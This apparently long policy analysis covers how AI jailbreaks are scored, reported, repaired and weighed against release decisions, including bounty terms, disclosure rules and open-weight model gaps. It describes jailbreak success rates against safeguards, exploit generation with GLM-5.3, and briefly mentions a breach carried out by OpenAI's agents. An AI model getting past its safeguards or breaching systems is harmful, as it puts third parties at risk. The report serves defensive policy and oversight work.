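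Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 of the framework on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, and finds the text strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the company helped write the text.

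### A baseline that moves

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so a rating can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The problem predates both scales. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the "baselining challenge" an open question that might benefit from a common industry approach.

A moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger. If each year's best jailbroken model made attackers 20% more effective than they were with existing tools, every jailbreak would look like a small gain, but after five years attackers would be about two and a half times as effective as at the start. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this problem, but it can treat help as dangerous long after everyone has it.

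The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If attackers can cheaply jailbreak one powerful model, its abilities arguably count as an existing tool, and a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a better-defended model counts as less serious. FAR.AI, which cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Most of the models Anthropic used to judge the Amazon report were its own earlier releases. A developer can therefore cite its own weaker safeguards to argue, perhaps correctly, that a new jailbreak doesn't matter.

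Discoverability can change much faster than capability gain. A secret technique that scores 0 for discoverability gets the top score the next day if somebody posts it publicly. Ratings therefore need a date, and developers need to revise them when new information comes out.

### Which attacker is the rating for?

Ease of use and ease of discovery matter most when the attackers are numerous and have little skill. For example, two jailbreaks might both score 3 for capability gain and 3 for scope on the Forum's system. If the first is easy to use and available online, it scores 12 in total. If the second needs expert steering and a very large computing budget to find, it scores 6. The second is far less useful than the first to petty criminals, but almost as useful to a state-backed team that can afford the experts and the computing.

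A single total score is useful to a developer deciding which of many reports to handle first, but much less useful to a government worried about hostile states. Publishing the four scores separately would solve most of this problem, because a reader concerned about a well-funded attacker could ignore the last two.

Resilient Cyber draws a related lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a model. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The government has since adopted an approach that considers these factors. Neither jailbreak scale has a score for evidence that attackers are already using a technique, which would be an obvious addition.

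Resilient Cyber also recommends that ratings reflect what a jailbroken model can access, since a customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than an agent that controls a company's servers. This access matters a great deal for prompt injection, where the attacker exploits somebody else's system, but less for misuse, because a user who wants to attack a third party can connect the model to their own tools.

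### Jailbreaks that add up

Rating jailbreaks one at a time can understate what an attacker could do with several. Suppose a cyberattack has five stages and an attacker has a separate narrow jailbreak for each. Each jailbreak might score close to 0 for breadth, but together they cover the whole attack. Scores for capability gain can also be too low, because other tools may already be able to do each stage separately. The attacker's main gain is that one model can carry out all five stages without a skilled person to connect them.

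Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting assessors raise a rating when a jailbreak combines with "other open findings", but the developer has to know about those findings. If three researchers each report one technique and a criminal keeps two more secret, the assessors see only three of the attack's five techniques. They also need to consider other companies' models, since attackers already switch models when one refuses.

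### Developers grading themselves

Judgement can only raise a level, so a developer cannot calculate a high level and then use judgement to lower it. But a developer can still grade leniently by choosing low scores in the first place, and the most important choice is whether to score capability gain as 0 or 1.

In the case of the Amazon report, a one-point disagreement over capability gain could move the finding up by more than one level. On Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same, capability gain would be 0 and the finding would be CJS-0. An assessor might instead give it 1, perhaps because nobody had tried the technique on harder flaws, and then the other scores would count. The scores for ease and discoverability would probably be high, because the technique was an ordinary request, had worked on more than one flaw, and was in a Fortune headline within days.

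Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running the system that rates their own flaws. It recommends a body such as OWASP instead, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the scoring project, so the recommendation is not neutral. Its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, though government agencies, banks and universities are also represented.

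Handing the scale to another organisation would not be enough if developers still supplied all the evidence. Capability gain is the easiest score to check independently, because a tester can give the same task to other models and compare the answers. The tester needs the original report for this, and Moussouris believed in June that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Developers could share such reports confidentially with several testers they did not choose.

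### No scale for biology or fraud

Both systems rate only cyber jailbreaks. If someone bypassed Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic and the government would have no common scale for rating how serious it was. Extending either system to biology would be difficult. The best test of capability gain in cybersecurity is to run the same task on other models and see whether the code works, but testing whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon could require dangerous laboratory work. Evaluators would have to rely more on expert judgement and harmless substitute tasks, and would probably disagree more about the score.

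A cyber scale would also leave out scams that involve no hacking, since Anthropic excludes them from its cyber classifiers. Trend Micro found a Russian-speaking fraudster using a jailbreak on Gemini. A jailbreak like that would fall outside the scale even if it helped him defraud thousands of people.

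## What happens when a jailbreak is found after release?

A developer that hosts its own model can usually fix the safeguards without taking the model offline. The harm a jailbreak does depends on how soon the developer learns of it and how long the fix takes. Developers rely partly on outsiders to report jailbreaks, but many outsiders have no good way to do so.

### From discovery to repair

A developer may discover a jailbreak in its own logs through offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays outsiders for jailbreaks, partly to test this monitoring. The company learns from the bounty reports which attacks succeeded, so it can check whether its monitors flagged them. If participants report 20 jailbreaks and the monitors had flagged only 15 of them, the monitors missed a quarter.

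When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the developer first has to reproduce it. This can take several tries, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A technique that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing three times in a row. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts prompt injections from third parties only if they work at least half the time. A similar rule for jailbreaks would exclude the 30% technique, although an attacker would need only three or four attempts on average.

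Retraining a classifier takes time, so a developer needs a temporary way to block a dangerous jailbreak. It can ban the accounts involved, make the filter block more requests on the subject, or withdraw the model, though the last two also affect honest users. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. However, its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then any block would come late. The announcement sets no deadline for less severe cases.

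For a lasting repair, the developer can add the technique and many variations of it to the classifier's training data and retrain. It should then test the classifier on variations left out of the training data, because testing only the reported prompts may miss a closely related attack that still works. It also needs to rerun older attacks, in case the repair has weakened another defence, and test a sample of harmless requests, in case the classifier now blocks more honest users.

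Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June included several of these steps. Within 18 days of the government's order, the company had compared the reported results with those of other models and trained a new classifier, and CAISI had tested the classifier. This timeline is a poor guide to normal repair times, because Anthropic had transferred staff to double its safeguards team in the month before launch and had reason to hurry while its newest model was offline. Some of the 18 days may also have been spent on negotiation rather than engineering.

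Anthropic says that in the few cases where the reported technique still gets past the new classifier, the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It gives no success rate for related techniques.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is plausible, because a developer can have a model generate many variations of each example for training. But they give no figures for how quickly this works or how many related attacks it stops. Such a repair can also block honest users more often, as the June repair did.

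Typical repair times are unknown outside the companies. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, but he and Barton-Cooper report that even it has no guarantee that a developer will act on a finding. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious the jailbreak is and set their own timetables.

A fast repair also does little good if the jailbreak goes unnoticed for weeks. Suppose criminals use one for 40 days before the developer learns of it, and the repair takes another 10 days. Halving the repair time would cut the total from 50 days to 45, while halving the discovery time would cut it to 30.

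### Warning other developers and governments

Other developers need to know about a jailbreak because the same technique may work on their models. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use this agreement.

Outsiders who find a jailbreak often have to warn each affected company themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who discovers a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each one. Separate reporting is reasonable for a software flaw when every company has a working channel for reports, but it is much harder for a jailbreak when some companies lack one.

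Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up under an executive order of 2 June. These commitments came from one company after a dispute with the government, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

### Where can outsiders report a jailbreak?

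By 2024, Anthropic and several other companies had signed voluntary White House commitments. These included a pledge to make it easier for third parties to report vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, the channels for reporting jailbreaks still differed widely. The table shows each company's terms between March and August 2026. A dash means that the company offers no jailbreak programme.

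| Company and channel | What it covers | Top payment | Confidentiality | Who grades reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that answer its set of biology questions | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, which applies even after a fix | Anthropic, using an internal rubric |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No agreement, but finders coordinate the timing of publication | Anthropic |
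| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass its biology challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI |
| Google, feedback in its products | Individual harmful answers | None | – | Google |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability reporting | None | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Problems with its models | None | – | SpaceXAI |

Both bounties require an application. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers, so they can attack it without using an ordinary account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms of both concern biology, so a technique that worked only for chemical weapons would not qualify for the main prizes.

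They also argue that people outside the bounties have no safe way to disclose a weapons jailbreak to a developer. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, which excludes jailbreaks from its general security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them in that bounty's rules. Anthropic also promises in the rules not to take legal action against people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith, but because jailbreaks are out of scope, a finder can't be sure that the promise applies.

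OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks too, although OpenAI runs the private biology programme all year (OpenAI, 2026). The public programme accepts reports of ways to evade account bans. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

Google pays up to $30,000 for reports of security flaws in its AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, but it does not pay for reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools for harmful answers. They could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but neither tool let them describe the method they had used to get the answer, and neither guaranteed a response.

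SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted without telling him, but someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing back has little reason to report the next one privately.

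### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some details confidential. Even after a developer fixes a jailbreak, the published technique may work on another company's model or help someone devise a variation. The answers that prove a biological jailbreak works can be dangerous in themselves, and so can details of how the classifiers work.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that it doesn't consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues", although it encourages people to report them by other means. OpenAI once took a similar view. In 2024 it wrote in its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform for bounty programmes, that safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

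This is partly true, because blocking one technique can leave the underlying weakness in place. But a developer can still block the technique, and it needs a report to know what to block. OpenAI has also since shown that a bounty can cover jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* asked participants to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI and participants can both check whether a prompt does this, even if the weakness is difficult to fix.

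### The case against silence and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that finders should keep dangerous prompts and answers confidential, but they object to agreements that cover everything and have no end date. Anthropic's participants need its consent to disclose even resolved jailbreaks, and OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 programme covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Under these terms, it is unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, and governments might not learn of it.

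Anthropic follows a different rule when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, with an allowance for when a patch comes out, unless there is a compelling security reason to wait. The comparison is imperfect because a software patch usually removes the flaw, while a repaired classifier may still miss a variation of the jailbreak. That difference could justify keeping the exact prompts secret for longer, but not permanently stopping a finder from saying that a universal jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it.

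The other half of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case concerns how developers grade reported jailbreaks. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so confirming a universal jailbreak hurts a company's publicity and may create evidence for a future lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks. The person who finds a jailbreak usually can't see the grading rubric and has no independent expert to appeal to.

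These are mostly arguments about incentives, supported by the writers' own experience. They don't show how many serious jailbreaks companies have hidden or graded too low, and the agreements would make that hard to measure. Secrecy also hasn't been total. Anthropic's researchers have published counts of the jailbreaks that participants found in several bounties, including some that embarrassed the company, though Anthropic chose what to publish and when.

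### An independent clearinghouse

As an immediate step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year, and let finders discuss their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want developers to explicitly permit finders to inform governments and other affected companies.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC works with every affected company on a fix and publishes an advisory once the fix is out, so no company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

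For a jailbreak, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. A finder whose identity the clearinghouse has checked submits a report.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a shared rubric, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited period for repairs.
4. After that period, it pays the finder from a fund supplied by the developers and helps the finder publish an account with credit.
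5. It publishes figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people have found, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

Suppose one technique works on four companies' models. Today, whoever finds it might sign an agreement with the first company that bars them from telling the others. With a clearinghouse, all four would learn of it on the same day. The published figures would also include the repair times now missing.

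Part of a system for reporting jailbreaks already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage. A company that ignores emails about jailbreaks could also ignore CERT/CC.

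A clearinghouse would also create risks. It would hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for thieves and spies. It would depend on money from the companies it graded. Publishing on a set date could be dangerous if the developer had no good fix by then, so the clearinghouse would need the power to extend the deadline without letting companies use extensions to bury a report.

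### What should a jailbreak be worth?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, sell it privately or publish it. Most people who look for jailbreaks would never sell one to a criminal, but a bounty also has to appeal to those who might. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no legitimate channels that pay well.

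The advertised prize matters less than what a finder expects to receive. Suppose a criminal offers $25,000 for a jailbreak and a company's bounty is $50,000, but the finder sees only a 40% chance of payment because someone else may have reported the technique first or the company may grade it harshly. The bounty is then worth $20,000 on average. The company could match the criminal by raising the prize to $62,500, or by raising the chance of payment to 50% through clearer rules and fairer grading.

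Paying only the first person to find a jailbreak makes later finders less likely to report theirs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak, so someone who later found a different one had no guarantee of payment. Anthropic offers its reward for each new universal jailbreak, which gives later finders a reason to come forward.

A company that fixes jailbreaks quickly can offer smaller bounties, because a jailbreak earns less from other buyers if it soon stops working. A jailbreak that could earn its seller $1,000 a week would be worth $26,000 if it lasted six months but only $2,000 if the developer fixed it in two weeks. A dishonest finder could still sell a jailbreak and then report it, but a quick fix would limit how long the buyers could use it.

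Bounties for different kinds of flaw also compete for skilled people's time. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI's top reward for ordinary security flaws now far exceeds its $50,000 prize for a biology jailbreak, but only exceptional findings qualify for it. The base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT is normally at most $30,000, so the jailbreak prize is not obviously low. OpenAI also applies the new rates to reports awaiting payment and tops up rewards from the previous 30 days, which gives people less reason to hold back a finding in the hope of a higher reward.

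Payment is a weak way to discourage publication, because many jailbreakers want recognition, which a non-disclosure agreement denies them. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell a company about its flaws. Anthropic doesn't pay for cyber jailbreaks but lets finders publish them. It pays for biological jailbreaks and forbids publication without its consent. After fixing a biological jailbreak, it could let the finder take credit and describe it in general terms, while keeping the prompts and answers secret. That would give people who now post their jailbreaks on X a reason to report them first.

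## How much resistance is enough to release a model?

A developer about to release a model can assume that somebody will jailbreak it and that the fix will take time, so it has to decide whether the harm people could do in the meantime is small enough to accept. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to decide. UK AISI, where several of the researchers work, presents the method as a way to connect safeguard tests to release decisions.

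The method applies only to models that could do serious harm without safeguards. For a weaker model, the developer can argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to do such harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this argument an inability safety case.

### From bypass effort to expected harm

Before testing, the hypothetical developer sets a limit on how much expected harm its model may add, such as deaths or financial damage per year. It then has to show that the model will stay within that limit. Each step in showing this depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

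| Step | What the developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Choose requests | Experts write harmful requests that an attacker would need answered | The requests resemble those of real attackers |
| Measure effort | Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many they get over time | The red-teamers are at least as skilled, motivated and well equipped as the attackers |
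| Add the cost of bans | A separate team estimates how long attackers need to get around a ban | The estimate allows for illegal methods that testers cannot use |
| Turn effort into harm | A model of attackers estimates how many would still succeed | Attackers give up as the work gets longer, and experts can judge how quickly |
| Compare with the threshold | The developer releases the model only if expected harm is below the threshold | Any errors in the estimates overstate the harm |
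| Keep testing after release | Red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks, and the developer responds within a month if the risk is rising towards the threshold | The harm takes longer than that to build up |

To estimate harm from jailbreaking effort, the developer adds the time spent on jailbreaking to the time an attack would otherwise take. Suppose a novice using a model without safeguards has a 10% chance of success after ten weeks of work. If getting past safeguards takes another 20 weeks, the novice reaches that 10% chance only after 30 weeks. If 40% of novices would persist for ten weeks but only 5% for 30, the safeguards cut the number who reach that chance to an eighth. The developer then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the model to find the model's uplift.

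Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) advises developers against relying on this as extra protection, because the strongest attackers can already bypass safeguards with little loss of quality. The study covers one family of models and uses harmless biology questions, so the loss on real weapons questions could differ. A developer that wants to count the loss as protection should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

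Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing after release. In their example, three months pass before the risk exceeds the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. The three-month estimate depends on their model of attackers, which they call a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

A bigger limitation is that the example covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to argue separately that nobody else could use the model to push the risk above the threshold. That would be hard to argue for cyberattacks in 2026, since Anthropic has already caught a state espionage team and experienced criminals using its models.

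### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the main inputs combine. Suppose 200 people a year want to use a model for a serious attack, 5% of them keep trying, and half of those find a working jailbreak. That gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 bypasses a year.

The attackers still have to finish the harmful task. If the developer repairs the jailbreak before they do so in 80% of cases, one attack a year remains. If it manages this in only 40% of cases, three remain. As a formula:

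remaining attacks = *N* × *q* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of would-be attackers, *q* the share who persist, *s* the share of those who succeed, and *r* the share of bypasses that the developer repairs in time. The result is an average, so if attacks happen independently, a result of one attack a year means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year, and three a year means a 95% chance.

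The next table varies one input at a time, using invented but plausible ranges.

| Input | Main estimate | Range | Remaining attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 200 | 50 to 1,000 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Share who persist | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.2 to 4 |
| Share of those who succeed | 50% | 30% to 70% | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Share repaired in time | 80% | 95% to 40% | 0.25 to 3 |

At the main estimates, the result is most sensitive to timely repair, which is also largely under the developer's control. Raising the repair share by a tenth, from 80% to 88%, would reduce the remaining attacks by 40%, while cutting any of the other three inputs by a tenth would reduce them by only 10%.

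The least certain inputs are the number of would-be attackers and the share who persist. Red-teaming gives some evidence about success rates, and a developer can time its own repairs, but nobody can survey would-be attackers about how long they would keep trying. The calculation gives 0.05 attacks a year if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges and 20 if both are at the top. A developer with a threshold of one attack a year could therefore pass easily or fail badly, depending on two numbers it mostly has to guess.

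The inputs can also change together. If one successful attacker posts the jailbreak online, the others no longer need to be persistent or skilled. If 120 of the 200 use it and the developer stops 80% of them in time, 24 attacks remain instead of one. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that plans for this by having red-teamers search social media and black markets after release. The developer also buys jailbreaks from black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

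### Fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons

One attack a year that gets past the safeguards could be a minor problem or a catastrophe, depending on the attack. Suppose a developer accepted $100 million a year in expected damage from each kind of misuse. The number of attacks it could tolerate would vary widely between kinds of misuse, depending on the damage per attack.

| Misuse | Damage per attack | Attacks within the limit |
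|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $50,000 | 2,000 a year |
| Serious cyberattack | $50 million | 2 a year |
| Biological attack | $1 trillion | 1 every 10,000 years |

By this standard, one attack a year would be negligible for fraud and tolerable for cyberattacks, but 10,000 times too many for biological weapons. This probably understates the difference, because society can recover and learn from a fraud, while a pandemic could kill millions before anyone improved the safeguards.

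Red-teaming alone cannot show that a biological attack would be that rare. Even ruling out a 5% success rate would take dozens of teams, by the earlier calculation. The case for releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities therefore also has to rest on other barriers, such as the difficulty of laboratory work and limits on who can use the model.

Developers have more time to repair a bypass when the misuse is biological, because a weapons project probably needs many exchanges with the model. If a cyberattack needs only one answer, the developer can't repair any of the five bypasses in the worked example in time, and all five become attacks.

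Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open question. For such harms, the developer has to prevent the first dangerous answer, so controlling access matters more than repairing safeguards afterward.

There are so many ways to commit fraud that no short list of test requests would cover them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that, when a harm can be carried out in many ways, testers could pick tasks that are especially close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get the model to do those, they probably can't get it to do the rest. But requiring more jailbreak resistance would not prevent fraud that needs no jailbreak, like the dating-app scheme.

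Requiring as much resistance for every kind of misuse as for biological weapons would also be a mistake. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Such a strict requirement would also burden honest users.

### Can attackers just wait for an open model?

The best argument against demanding strong safeguards is that attackers can soon download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Some may switch to a closed model with weaker safeguards, since the *AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

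UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests, and the networks had no active defenders.

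Safeguards barely hindered these tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused a task, UK AISI asked again a few times. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports similar gaps. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap in general ability since January at four months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. It is less clear that the gap is closing in general, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, slightly shorter than the May 2026 estimate.

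GLM-5.3 is the most important case because it can build complete exploits with little human help, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI and CAISI reached similar conclusions about the previous version of GLM.

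Safeguards on closed models can only delay attackers from gaining an ability. In the worked example, weak repair leaves three attacks a year and strong repair leaves one. If attackers get an equally capable open model after six months, strong repair prevents about one attack in total, rather than two every year. Preventing that one attack could still matter a lot if it were serious.

Developers of closed models keep releasing better ones. If each new model has strong safeguards, attackers who rely on open models stay several months behind the most capable systems. This delay helps defenders only if they get access to those systems and use the time well.

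### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing gives the best evidence so far on how defenders use a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not use it. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month each. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

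The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but Mosk found no change in the number exploited. Doubling the number of disclosed flaws would halve the exploited share even if attackers behaved exactly as before. The result shows that publishing many more flaws did not lead to more attacks. It is also consistent with defenders finding some flaws before attackers could.

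The size of the benefit is uncertain because Anthropic did not choose the organisations at random and disclosure rules differ between countries. According to a summary in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, disclosures rose by only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

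Defenders can lose much of a head start if updates reach users slowly. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. They did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who fix a flaw can therefore help attackers if the fix becomes public before users can install it.

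Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would accelerate existing trends rather than cause a sudden jump in risk. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of major harm.

A wave of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them, so the wave does not settle the question.

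Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, replies that attackers adapt faster because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

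The estimates of the gap cover general ability and cybersecurity, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its tests. A delay may be worth less in biology, because countries can't produce new vaccines and protective equipment as quickly as a company can patch software. But even a short delay would be valuable if it prevented a single biological attack.

### Restrict, delay or release anyway?

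A developer whose safeguards don't resist jailbreaks well enough can release the model to fewer people, delay the release, or release it despite the known weaknesses. Companies did all three in 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after mitigating the universal cyber jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, although the institute expected to find more. In the worked example's terms, OpenAI is betting on a high repair share. That could be reasonable for attacks that take many exchanges, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how quickly OpenAI finds and fixes new jailbreaks.

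Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. If Fasano and colleagues are right about how easily those safeguards fail, the delay achieved little, though a longer one might have given defenders more time. Z.ai cannot fix or recall an open model after releasing it, so it needs a stricter test before release than a developer that hosts its own model.

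Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview reduced the number of people who could misuse it. Suppose vetting keeps out 99% of the 200 would-be attackers. The two who get in may not need a jailbreak, because the model has fewer safeguards. If monitoring stops 80% of their attacks, an average of 0.4 attacks a year would still succeed, compared with one after a public release. If five attackers got through vetting instead of two, the restricted release would lead to as many successful attacks as a public one.

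Restricting access also leaves out many defenders. Mosk found that independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, reported about half as many flaws in the software of organisations that had it. They moved to other companies' software instead, which may have been useful, since those companies had less help from AI. But firms in China and Russia could not get access at all.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the model's advanced cyber capabilities rather than the whole model. Under the plan in *Path to Astra*, only a small group of testers got those capabilities at first. Most customers could use Astra for other work, and OpenAI did not have to rely on safeguards alone to control its most dangerous abilities. The restriction still depends on the public version's safeguards, because a jailbreak could give ordinary users some of the restricted capabilities. OpenAI's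 own jailbreak tests do not rule this out.

In November OpenAI also limited a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. How long such restrictions are worth keeping depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved about 81% of the goals, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. These results suggest that restricting the OpenAI model still denies attackers some help with complex attacks, but much less with simple ones.
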